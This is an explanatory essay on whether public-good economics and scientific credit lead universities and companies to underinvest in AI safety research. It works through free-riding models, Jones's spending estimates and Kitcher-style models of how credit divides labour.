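# Public goods and private prestige in AI research: do incentives disfavour safety work?

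## What the claim says

Some researchers and economists argue that the rewards in artificial intelligence (AI) research discourage safety work. They say the benefits of safety research spread to everyone, so nobody pays its producers in full, whereas advances in what AI systems can do bring fame, careers and money to the people who make them. If both claims are right, universities and companies will do less safety work than would be good for the world, even if nobody in them is careless.

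A doctoral student might have to choose between two year-long projects. In the first, she would improve a training method to raise a language model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. In the second, she would look for a failure in models that companies already sell. For example, she might suspect that a chatbot gives sound medical advice at the start of a conversation but recommends dangerous doses after an hour.

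If the first project works, she has a measurable result that reviewers can check and other groups will cite when they beat it. A company may also hire her to repeat the work and sell the better product. If the second project works, it mainly benefits patients, who will never know about it, and every company whose model had the same fault and can now fix it for free. The company whose fault she exposed may not be grateful, and she may not be able to get the data in the first place. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), outside researchers will probably need protection from legal liability before they can study deployed models through dedicated research access, and without it they will have to rely on partnerships between public bodies and companies.

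The example is a little unfair to the second project. The claim is about averages, so it allows for cases where a researcher becomes well known for finding a striking failure, or where a two-point gain on a benchmark is never cited.

### The terms

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or work better or more cheaply. Some work is clearly one or the other, but much of it is both. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) lists tools that detect harmful output, testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms and incident response procedures as safety work that is distinct from capabilities work. It describes other safety work as closely linked to capabilities, including efforts to make systems more reliable and research on alignment, which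 tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The overlap affects who pays for safety work. Customers want reliable models, so a company can earn money by improving reliability, but it is less clear who would pay extra for a better shutdown mechanism.

Economists sort goods by two questions. Does one person's use leave less for others? If so, the good is rival. Can the owner shut people out? If so, it is excludable. The two answers give four kinds of good, here with examples from Blomquist and colleagues:

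| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can easily stop others from using it. Safety research only partly meets this definition. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the computing power, money and skilled people it requires are all rival and excludable. For example, an engineer who is testing one model for flaws can't test another at the same time. The knowledge that safety research produces is closer to a public good. Patents and trade secrets can hold knowledge back for a while, but AI researchers have usually published openly, and a method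 for making models safer tends to reach the whole field eventually.

In economics, a spillover, or externality, is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than the one who causes it. The student's finding has a beneficial spillover when it protects people who never paid for it, and a capability advance has a harmful one when it makes malicious software easier to write. Appropriability is the degree to which whoever produces a result can keep its value for themselves; a patent raises it and open publication lowers it. Low appropriability makes free riding tempting, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it.

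Academics also work for credit, the recognition they earn from peers through citations, awards, authorship and academic posts. Prestige is accumulated credit. By convention, credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, which may help explain why some topics attract more people than others.

### The premises

Set out in order, the claim runs:

1. Those who produce safety research capture only a small part of its benefits.
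2. Peers reward capability gains with credit, and markets reward them with money, more generously than either rewards safety.
3. Researchers and companies respond to these rewards when they choose what to work on.
4. Therefore researchers and companies do less safety work than would be best for society.

Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Supporting the first would require tracing how much of a safety result's benefit its producer recovers through sales, avoided lawsuits or reputation, and how much goes to rivals and the public. Blomquist and colleagues give the theoretical reason to expect the producer to recover little. A company pays for safety measures itself but "cannot fully capture" the benefits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on whether compulsory insurance could help to govern the most capable AI systems, adds a second reason. Exploratory research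 requires a large investment before anyone knows what it will yield, and its benefits then spill over to others. The paper therefore expresses a "strong" suspicion that too little exploratory safety research takes place. That suspicion applies less readily to a company fixing a known fault in its own product.

The same paper describes all AI research and development, including safety research, as mostly intangible, and intangible results tend to spill over. Rivals can copy a published training method as freely as a published safety test. If every kind of AI research spills over, the first premise predicts too little of every kind, with no tilt away from safety in particular. The tilt follows only if safety research spills over more than capabilities research does, or if the second premise accounts for it.

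The second premise is a comparison, so evidence for it must compare safety work with capability work on measures such as citations to similar papers, prizes, conference acceptance, and pay for people with similar skills. The result can't be assumed in advance. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) identifies mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a model, as one branch of safety research that suits academic careers rather well. It lends itself to papers and doesn't need the largest models, which universities often can't get. Other safety research has had fewer of the tools of academic competition, such as benchmarks. *Race to the Top*, an essay in favour of safety benchmarks, describes benchmarks as ubiquitous in most of machine learning but rare in safety, and recommends building them partly because they would give researchers a professional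 reason to take up safety problems.

Companies make this comparison in terms of profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) stresses that the leading developers are private firms with a reason to beat competitors and win market share, whatever their stated missions. It also concedes that safety may be profitable where customers demand it or where companies fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition may distort this calculation. Whether the second premise is true could therefore depend on the market.

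The third premise may be the hardest of the three to establish, though it sounds like common sense. Someone who cares deeply about safety may choose to work on it at half the pay, and data on who works on what at one time cannot show how many others would switch if the pay changed. The best evidence would come from counting who switched after a change in the rewards, such as a new prize, grant or legal duty. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of firms racing to develop highly general AI, and the title roughly summarises the result. Such a model works out what firms would do if they responded to incentives as assumed, so it cannot replace data on whether real firms respond that way.

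### Too little, or only a small share

People often support the conclusion by citing the share of papers that are about safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, for instance, counts 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. That share could be far too small or large enough, because safety can be important without taking up half of a field's research, as with fire safety in research on buildings.

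A shortfall in safety research is a gap between the work that people do and the work that would be best. Safety's share of AI research measures only the work that people do. Establishing a shortfall requires showing that the total benefit of another year of safety research, counting everyone who gains from it, would exceed its cost (economists have a formal condition for this). A field with a small share of safety work could have no shortfall if the remaining problems were minor or if more people would not help to solve them, and a field with a large share could still have one.

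The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the shortfall even if they accept every number in the count. The first three premises, if true, give a reason to expect some shortfall, but they don't establish its size. Government grants, philanthropy, regulation or a plain wish to do good may counteract the pressure those premises describe.

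### Two arguments joined

The claim is best read as a composite of two arguments, one from economics about public goods and one about recognition in science. No canonical text seems to put the two together.

The public-good half of the claim is more than twenty years old. In *Existential Risks*, a philosopher's survey of threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its potential, Bostrom (2002) gave several reasons why ordinary habits of managing risk would fail against them. One was that nobody can learn from a first mistake of that size. Another was that reductions in such risks are "global public goods" which "may therefore be undersupplied by the market". This one-sentence remark covers nuclear war and engineered viruses as well as badly programmed superintelligence. It is about reducing risk, so it applies to research only if the research does reduce the risk.

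Even readers who accept the economics have disagreed about what type of good safety is. In an online discussion titled *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, one participant objected that safety from extinction is not a commons, because use depletes a commons. The participant compared it instead to a lighthouse, which guides every ship at once, and noted that townspeople and shipowners did fund some lighthouses through donations and sponsorship, but that no market price showed how many were worth building. Another participant replied that risky behaviour is the scarce resource, because the more risks one party takes, the fewer others can take before the total becomes unacceptable. The lighthouse comparison implies that there is too little safety research, while the reply implies that there is too much dangerous development. Both problems can exist at once, but they call for different remedies.

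Others in the thread argued that there was little dilemma, since anyone who helps to prevent extinction also saves their own life. That is true, and it makes this case different from that of a herdsman who spares the pasture while his neighbours ruin it. The problem is therefore smaller, but a person who weighs only their own survival will still put in less effort than everyone together would want.

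By 2023, writers on AI policy could mention the idea in passing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which proposes a joint international project on safety research, notes in a footnote that AI safety, as a public good, "may be underfunded by default". The report by Blomquist and colleagues, led from Oxford with sixteen authors in several countries, discusses the idea at length, and an appendix collects four official and expert statements from 2024. Two of these apply the term "public good" to AI safety. Scientists from China and the West, meeting in Venice, asked the world to recognise AI safety as a public good, and an earlier Chinese report, released in Shanghai, used the same phrase as its title but emphasised shared capacity to govern AI. The other two use the term differently. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed, promotes AI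 itself as a global public good, and an advisory body to the United Nations applied the term to pooled scientific knowledge. Such statements are good evidence that the idea has spread, but not of how much of the benefit a safety researcher captures.

Blomquist and colleagues are themselves wary of the "public good" label. If companies come to expect that they must pay for every safety advance alone and then share it, they may invest less, which would make the free riding worse.

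*who aligns the alignment researchers*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to stating both halves of the claim. It considers a self-interested researcher who must choose between capabilities and alignment. If she values her own life at $6.5 million, a typical figure in studies of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and there is a 5% chance that her work lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by five percentage points, the benefit to her is 0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million, or $16,250. The essay compares this with the $440,000 in income she would lose over five years by living on a graduate stipend of $35,000 when she could earn $123,000 as a software engineer. If she counted all eight billion lives, at $20 million each, the same calculation would give a benefit of $400 trillion.

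The gap between the $16,250 benefit to the researcher and the $400 trillion benefit to everyone illustrates the public-good argument. But the calculation assumes that the average researcher removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, so eighty of them would eliminate the 20% danger that the author uses as an example. That is far too generous, and a more realistic figure would make the selfish case for safety work even weaker. The $440,000 figure is also misleading, because graduate students in capabilities live on stipends too. The author could not find salaries for the two kinds of research and says the whole argument may depend on the difference in pay. Under other assumptions, the calculation favours safety work. If the researcher cares about 150 other people a tenth as much as about herself, and values life five times as highly as the average person, the benefit passes $1.2 million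 and she should choose safety.

The essay's discussion of recognition is brief but more interesting. Anyone can test whether a new system does what its makers promise, so praise for capability work tends to follow real achievement. Nobody knows exactly what a solution to alignment would look like, so a researcher can earn praise for work that merely seems useful. The author also raises the objection that products may depend on alignment research as much as on capabilities research. The example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Where safety methods become part of what companies sell, commercial money could speed up safety research too. The author thinks this is possible but does not take it for granted.

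## Why the benefits of safety work go mostly to others

A unit of a public good serves everyone at once, so it is worth producing if the total value people place on it exceeds its cost. A loaf of bread, by contrast, has to be worth its cost to the one person who eats it. The best amount of a public good is the one at which everyone's marginal benefits (what each person gains from one more unit) sum to the marginal cost (what that unit costs to produce). Economists call this Samuelson's condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set it out in a famous 1954 article. Bergstrom (2002), in *Allocation and Distribution*, points out that Erik Lindahl and Howard Bowen had both seen it earlier.

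A company that decides alone pays for another unit of safety work as long as its own benefit exceeds the cost, and it ignores what the unit is worth to anyone else.

### A worked example

Suppose ten companies build AI models and together pay for G units of safety research, at a cost of 1 per unit. Each company can use all the results and gains 4√G from them. The square root makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, as happens when researchers fix the easiest faults first. One more unit is worth 2/√G to each company.

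A company acting alone stops paying when 2/√G = 1, which gives G = 4. Once the total reaches four units, nobody will buy a fifth, whoever paid for the first four. Samuelson's condition adds up the benefits of all ten companies, so 10 × 2/√G = 1, which gives √G = 20 and G = 400. Voluntary provision reaches 1% of the best amount. If the companies split the cost equally, their accounts look like this:

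| | Total research (G) | Each company's gain | Each company's payment | Each company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | 4 | 8 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Best for the ten together | 400 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

All ten companies would be far better off with 400 units, but each has a reason to stop contributing. A company that withholds its 40 units still gains about 76 from the remaining 360, so it loses about 4 in benefits and saves 40.

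The hundredfold gap depends heavily on the square root. If each company instead gains 4 ln G, a logarithmic curve that flattens faster, one more unit is worth 4/G to each. A company acting alone still stops at G = 4, but the best total for the ten is now G = 40. The gap is therefore tenfold, even though the number of companies, the cost and the voluntary amount are unchanged. Estimating the size of a shortfall requires knowing both how many people benefit and how quickly further safety research becomes less useful, and the second is much harder to find out.

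More beneficiaries widen the gap under either curve. If ninety other organisations used the research and each gained as much from it as each company does, the best amount would rise to 40,000 units with the square root and 400 with the logarithm, while the voluntary amount would stay at 4.

However, it would not fall to zero. According to the lecture notes *Public Goods* (2017), individuals may provide some of a public good without any government, though less than the efficient amount. Safety teams inside AI companies are therefore no evidence against the public-good argument, which implies that companies will do some safety work. The example also shows why a modest subsidy might achieve nothing. If a government paid for three units, the companies would cut their own provision from four units to one, leaving the total at four. Economists call this crowding out, and *On the private provision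 of public goods* analyses in general how far it goes.

The example leaves out two complications. First, the best amount of a public good generally depends on who has the money, which the example doesn't show because it measures every benefit in money and gives each company the same curve. Bergstrom illustrates this with a couple, Claude and Dorothy, who share a budget. Claude cares more about the public good than Dorothy does, so the larger his share of the budget, the more of the good they should buy. Second, somebody has to find out what the good is worth to each person, and people will tell the truth about that only if it suits them. A company that expects to be billed in proportion to its benefit has an obvious reason to understate that benefit.

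### Discovering, adopting and refraining

In the example, safety is a total to which everyone's contributions add. Many public goods work differently. In his book *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett sorted global public goods by whose effort determines the supply, and Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applied Barrett's types to AI. Four of them matter here:

| Type | What the supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is it hard to enforce an agreement? |
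|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or one coalition | Defence against asteroids, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons | Yes |

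Barrett's fifth type, coordination, covers common standards such as those for measuring time. These need no enforcement once enough countries have joined.

Wulfsohn wrote about "friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that is safe and used for the benefit of all humanity. He assumed that governments would lead its development, because Barrett's framework deals with governments' incentives. He classed the technical problems, such as giving an AI the right values and keeping control of it, as single best effort. One country can find it worthwhile to pay for asteroid defence by itself, and Wulfsohn thought that governments would probably make a substantial attempt at these problems too, provided they were not racing each other.

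Wulfsohn was more worried about politics. A government that controlled a superintelligence could keep its benefits for one country, or for the leader's allies. Preventing this is a case of mutual restraint, because every country capable of building one has to hold back. Governments that expect a rival to seize the benefits may also race to build a superintelligence first and neglect the technical problems. He took some hope from the taboo on using nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, even when doing so would have brought a military advantage.

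Companies lead AI development today, but Barrett's types are still useful because "safety work" covers several tasks that fail for different reasons. One task is discovering a safety method, such as a reliable test for hidden flaws in a model. Once a group publishes a method, nobody needs to find it again. A single actor who values the method at more than it costs will therefore supply it to everyone. Discovery fails when no actor values the method that much, when each waits for another to go first, or when the finder keeps it secret. But discovery doesn't always fit the single-best-effort type. In much of science, many groups each add a small piece, so progress depends more on their total effort, as in the example of the ten companies.

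Developers then have to adopt the method. If a failure anywhere can hurt people everywhere, as when a model helps someone design a virus, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer. Suppose a precaution costs each of ten companies 1 and saves each of them a loss of 5, but only if all ten take it. A company that trusts the other nine to take it will join, since it gains 4, but one that doubts any of them will stay out, since it would probably spend 1 for nothing. Universal adoption and no adoption are therefore both stable. Inspections that let the companies trust one another could be enough to move them from no adoption to universal adoption, but more research funding would not be. The problem is smaller for failures that hurt only a developer's own customers, such as bad medical advice, because those customers can go elsewhere.

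Refraining from a dangerous step is harder. Suppose that releasing a model earns a company 3 but adds enough danger to cost each of the ten companies 1, itself included. Releasing leaves the company 2 better off whatever the others do. But if all ten release, each earns 3, loses 10 and ends up 7 worse off than if they had all held back. Even a company that was certain the other nine would hold back would gain by releasing, so trust isn't enough to prevent it. Deterring a release would take a penalty of more than 2.

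The public-good argument is therefore more convincing for restraint, which requires someone to enforce an agreement, than for discovery, which one willing actor can supply. This is a problem for the claim that research incentives disfavour safety work, because most of what people call safety research is discovery.

### Capabilities research is also a public good

Rivals can copy a published training method as freely as a published safety test. The public-good argument therefore explains a bias towards capabilities research only if the two kinds of research also differ in some other way.

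*The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, asserts that companies have stronger reasons to add to dangerous AI capability than to defences against it. Leigh thinks capability brings a company profit or strategic advantage, whereas safety spending yields "largely social gains" that rivals and future generations share. In his model, the chance of human extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, which includes more powerful and more autonomous models, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, which includes alignment research, testing and monitoring.

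Leigh's lecture is good evidence that an economist with a seat in government finds the argument persuasive, but it doesn't measure either kind of gain, so it doesn't show how large the difference is.

The difference could lie in appropriability, the share of the research's value that a company keeps. A company can use a better training method for a year before anyone else learns of it, and in that time customers pay for the better model. If the same company finds a way to stop its model helping with biological weapons, most of the people it protects are not customers and will never pay. This explanation seems right for biological weapons but less so for research that makes a model more reliable, which customers do pay for. Comparing the incentives fairly would require knowing what share of the value companies keep from each kind of research. If they kept 40% from capabilities research and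 10% from safety research, they would have a much stronger incentive to work on capabilities, but if the shares were equal, appropriability would not favour either.

The difference could also lie in the harm that capabilities research does. Suppose an advance creates benefits worth B and does harm worth H to other people. The developer keeps a share s of the benefits and pays for none of the harm. Its private return is then s × B, while the return to society is B − H. The private return is the larger of the two only if

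H > (1 − s) × B.

If s is 40%, companies have a reason to do too much capabilities research only when the harm exceeds 60% of the benefit. Below that level they have a reason to do too little, even though the research is dangerous. Leigh believes that the private return can exceed the social one when the danger is counted in full. This is easy to accept if AI has a real chance of killing everyone, but it depends on how likely that is. Someone who expects AI mostly to cure diseases could accept the same algebra and conclude that the world needs more capabilities research as well as more safety research.

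### Developers have something to lose

People who run AI companies would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Participants in the forum discussion of extinction risk raised this as an objection to the comparison with a commons. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much avoiding such a risk is worth to each person. American agencies typically value one life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000.

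At $100,000 per person, the benefit to a company's 5,000 staff is $500 million for their lives alone. If the company is worth $500 billion, a 1% chance of losing it all also costs its owners $5 billion. These sums would pay for a great deal of safety research, so critics are right that self-interest is a real motive. But at the same value per person, the benefit to about 340 million Americans is $34 trillion, which is thousands of times as much, so the company's own stake is a tiny share of the total.

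The company also could not buy full protection with its $5.5 billion, because its rivals would go on building similar systems. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma". Each lab reasons that slowing down would not change what happens, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race. The belief that it may be safer has little to do with spillovers, because a developer that overrates its own caution would keep racing even if it had to bear all the harm from a disaster.

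A large actor has more reason to pay. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough from a collective good to provide it even if that member has to pay the whole cost. If the total benefit in the worked example stays at 40√G but one dominant company receives half of it, or 20√G, that company keeps paying until 10/√G = 1, so G = 100. The other nine pay nothing, because another unit is then worth only about 0.11 to each of them. The supply is 25 times what ten equal companies would provide, but a quarter of what would be best.

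Bergstrom reaches the same fraction with two people who each gain √Y from an amount Y of a public good. If one of them controls all the resources and thinks only of himself, he buys a quarter of a unit, while one unit would be best for the two together. Bergstrom writes that this selfish buyer "still leaves some crumbs" for the other.

When a good is useless until it is finished, a large actor may eliminate the shortfall by paying for all of it. If such a safety method costs 50 and is worth 60 to the dominant company, that company will pay for it and everyone else will get it free. Asteroid defence is similar. A world with a few very large AI developers may therefore produce more safety discoveries than a world with a hundred small ones. Size helps less with adopting precautions or holding back, because a dominant company can't do either on behalf of its competitors.

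A national government is a better candidate than any company to fund safety work, since it can count the benefits to its whole population. But Leigh gives reasons to doubt that governments will pay. Each can hope that another country will pay instead. People not yet born, who may have the most to lose, cannot vote or buy insurance. A government that prevents a disaster also has trouble taking credit for it, because voters see nothing happen.

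### How much would be worth spending

Jones arrived at $100,000 by trying to calculate the best amount directly. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. In response, the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year. Jones concedes that 4% can hardly be called the right amount. But he thinks it shows that people will accept large losses to avoid a small chance of death, and a 1% chance of extinction from AI would be about three times as deadly as Covid-19.

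In the model, a typical person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or doesn't. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

Here u is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β discounts it for being in the future. At the best choice, the last dollar takes away as much satisfaction today as it adds in expected future life. Jones rearranges this condition into a product of three numbers, with s as the share of income that goes on safety:

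s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones begins with deliberately low values: 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 for the value of life, since $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Even these values would justify spending 1.8% of income, which is their product.

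For the full calculation he has to say how spending reduces risk, and he assumes an exponential curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of this risk, and α sets how quickly the removable part shrinks as total spending Nx grows. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%. The baseline also gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

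Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
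| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

Better methods don't always justify more spending. When spending becomes very effective, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit.

The best amount to spend is well above zero in all of these cases, which makes the result look more robust than it is. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of spending in the baseline buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys only 30 cents' worth, so the best amount to spend is zero. It is also zero if only a tenth of the risk is removable, or if spending is five times less effective.

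To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran ten million simulations, drawing the risk at random from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the other main assumptions from similarly wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. (Leigh gives "above 8 per cent" as Jones's baseline, but that figure is this average.) The best amount was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, so fewer than one run in fifty fell in between. Raising the ceiling on the risk from 2% to 10% lifted the average to 20.7% and cut the share of zeros to 12.8%. Jones reads these results as a strong case for spending, though they are also close to an all-or-nothing answer.

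He told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In slides for a talk in August 2025, Jones more modestly described a third of that, about $100 billion, as straightforward to justify. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future.

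The weakest part of Jones's calculation is the effectiveness of the spending. The value of a life rests on extensive research, and the 1% risk is at least supported by a survey. But he had no data on what share of the risk could be removed or what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and he chose one half for both. Nobody knows what an extra trillion dollars would do for AI safety. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this problem in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He observed that both the deaths from Covid and the costs of preventing them were clear, whereas it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. He put all AI investment at roughly 1% of American GDP, so Jones's baseline would have the country spend about sixteen times as much on making AI safe as on building it.

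Lashkari was also wary of the survey, which asked 2,778 AI researchers about the danger and got median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He listed several biases that could inflate such answers. He also quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction. This objection only partly weakens Jones's argument, because his baseline risk is 1%, a fifth of the lower median. But by Jones's approximation, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk is less than a third of that baseline, and people who consider the scenario fanciful would put the risk far lower still.

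Even at face value, the 15.8% covers more than research. Jones's x includes anything that lowers the risk, which could include building AI more slowly or sticking to narrow medical systems, and he does not say which measures would work. Lashkari doubted that x can be separated from AI development, since most leading proposals for reducing the danger would also change how companies develop AI.

The model also leaves out free riding. Everyone in it is the same typical person and spends the same amount, so Jones calculates what would be best (the Samuelson side of the comparison) but not what separate actors would do. He does remark that the actions of AI labs have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, but he leaves the analysis to others. In slides, Lashkari likewise asks whether the private decisions are inefficient and what exactly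 the spillovers are.

Jones's figures allow a rough answer for a simple case in which his population is split into ten equal groups, each caring only about its own members. The first dollar a group spends still buys three dollars' worth of safety, but nine-tenths of that goes to the other groups, leaving its own members with 30 cents' worth. With this curve, none of the groups spends anything, although spending 15.8% of GDP would be best for them all. A single government acting for the whole population would count the full three dollars as a benefit, so it would spend the money. Jones used American incomes and lives, so on his assumptions the United States would gain by paying even if every other country took a free ride.

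## How scientific credit steers the choice of topic

Academics produce a great deal of knowledge that nobody can sell. A mathematician can't charge people for using her theorem, and she could wait for a colleague to prove it, yet mathematicians keep proving theorems. Her university pays her a salary, but that doesn't explain why she picks hard problems or hurries to publish. Sociologists and economists usually attribute this behaviour to scientific credit.

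Under the priority rule, the first person to publish a discovery gets the credit for it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses as an epigraph a 1957 passage in which the sociologist Robert Merton argued that property rights in science "become whittled down to just this one": other people's recognition that the scientist brought the result into being. She can claim that recognition only by publishing, which gives the result away, so the step that earns her a private reward also creates a public good.

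Dasgupta and David brought this idea into economics in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) and returned to science's reward system in *Toward a new economics of science* (1994). Dasgupta's later paper with Siniscalco (1996) distinguishes science, which treats knowledge as a public good and uses priority to get people to disclose it, from technology, which treats knowledge as a private good and protects it with patents and copyrights. In this sense, a training method is science if a university group publishes it and technology if a company keeps it secret. Credit doesn't pay for laboratories, though, and Dasgupta and David concluded in 1985 that science would continue to need public subsidies.

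Prestige is the usual remedy for free riding in research, and academics do plenty of capabilities research even though it is a public good once published. The fact that safety knowledge is a public good therefore isn't enough to show that incentives disfavour safety work. Peers would also have to misallocate credit between topics, giving safety research less than its value to society would justify.

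There is some reason to expect scientific credit to disfavour safety work, because credit comes from other researchers, who mostly cite work they can use. The inventor of a training method that a thousand groups adopt may get a thousand citations, but a finding about dangerous medical advice gets none from the patients it protects. Credit therefore rewards researchers for helping their peers, but only indirectly for helping anyone else. This needn't hurt all safety research, since a safety test that other groups adopt earns citations just as a training method does. The disadvantage falls on work whose users are outside research, and perhaps also on work whose success is hard to measure.

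### Dividing people between methods

Philosophers have given a more favourable account of what credit does. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work, so every chemist sensibly chooses it. But only model building would have succeeded, so the chemists "are still working on the problem".

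Kitcher's formulas are easier to follow with some invented numbers. Suppose 100 chemists are trying to find the structure, and each can use crystallography or model building. With plenty of chemists using it, crystallography has a 60% chance of success, and model building has a 30% chance. Each extra chemist closes about a tenth of the gap between a method's current chance and its maximum. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which keeps the algebra simple. If everyone uses crystallography, the community has a 60% chance of finding the structure.

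Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize for the discovery, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. When all 100 use crystallography, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first chemist to try model building would have a chance of almost 3%, so she switches, and others follow until 68 people use crystallography and 32 build models. Each then has a chance of about 0.9%, and nobody gains by switching. The community's chance of success is now 88.7%. The best possible split, with about 53 people using crystallography, would raise it only to 89.4%.

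The selfish chemists thus do far better than the high-minded ones. When methods respond this quickly to extra people, the number who choose the first method settles near

n = N × p₁ / (p₁ + p₂),

where N is the number of scientists and p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' maximum chances of success. Kitcher concludes that a thirst for fame and fortune can help a community to find the truth.

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applies similar reasoning to the rule itself. Strevens argues that the rule spreads effort among research programmes in the way that benefits society most, even though it can seem unfair that a scientist who finishes a week late gets nothing. It works especially well where a second success adds little to the first. This condition fits the discovery of a safety method but poorly fits checking whether a model is dangerous, because a second team that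 repeats the check independently may be worth nearly as much as the first. The priority rule gives that second team little reason to do the work.

Neither account shows that credit divides people well between topics. Kitcher's chemists are all trying to find the same structure, so the prize is the same for every method and only the chances of success differ. Capabilities and safety research offer different prizes, and peers decide how large each one is. Kitcher leaves open how labour should be divided between fields and how much science a society should want given its other aims. He also says it would be "highly surprising" if the existing institutions of science were the best ones.

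### Dividing people between topics

Suppose 100 AI researchers care only about credit. Each year their peers give 90 units of credit to capabilities research and 10 to safety research, and the people working on a topic share its credit equally. If 80 worked on capabilities and 20 on safety, each capabilities researcher would earn 1.125 units (90/80) and each safety researcher 0.5 (10/20). People would leave safety until 90 worked on capabilities and 10 on safety, when everyone would earn 1 unit. This is Kitcher's formula again, with amounts of credit in place of chances of success.

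The calculation does not depend on what either topic is worth to society, so the split could be exactly right or badly wrong. To see how wrong it could be, suppose that n people working on capabilities produce a social value of √n, while n people working on safety produce v × √n, where v is the value of safety research relative to capabilities research.

| Relative value of safety research (v) | Best split (capabilities/safety) | Split that credit produces | Social value lost |
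|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90/10 | 90/10 | None |
| 1 | 50/50 | 90/10 | 11% |
| 2 | 20/80 | 90/10 | 29% |

The losses are smaller than the distance between the splits might suggest, because the first few people on a topic do its most valuable work. They would be larger if capabilities research did harm that offset some of its benefits. With the square-root curve, though not with every curve, credit would produce the best split in every row if peers gave each topic credit in proportion to the total social value it produced. The priority rule could then, in principle, solve the problem by itself.

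In this example, peers give capabilities nine times as much total credit as safety, yet every researcher earns the same amount, because people keep moving to the better-rewarded topic until its advantage disappears. Equal average citations for safety and capabilities papers would therefore not show that peers value the two topics correctly. A lasting gap in credit per person would mean that something stops people from moving or that they care about something besides credit.

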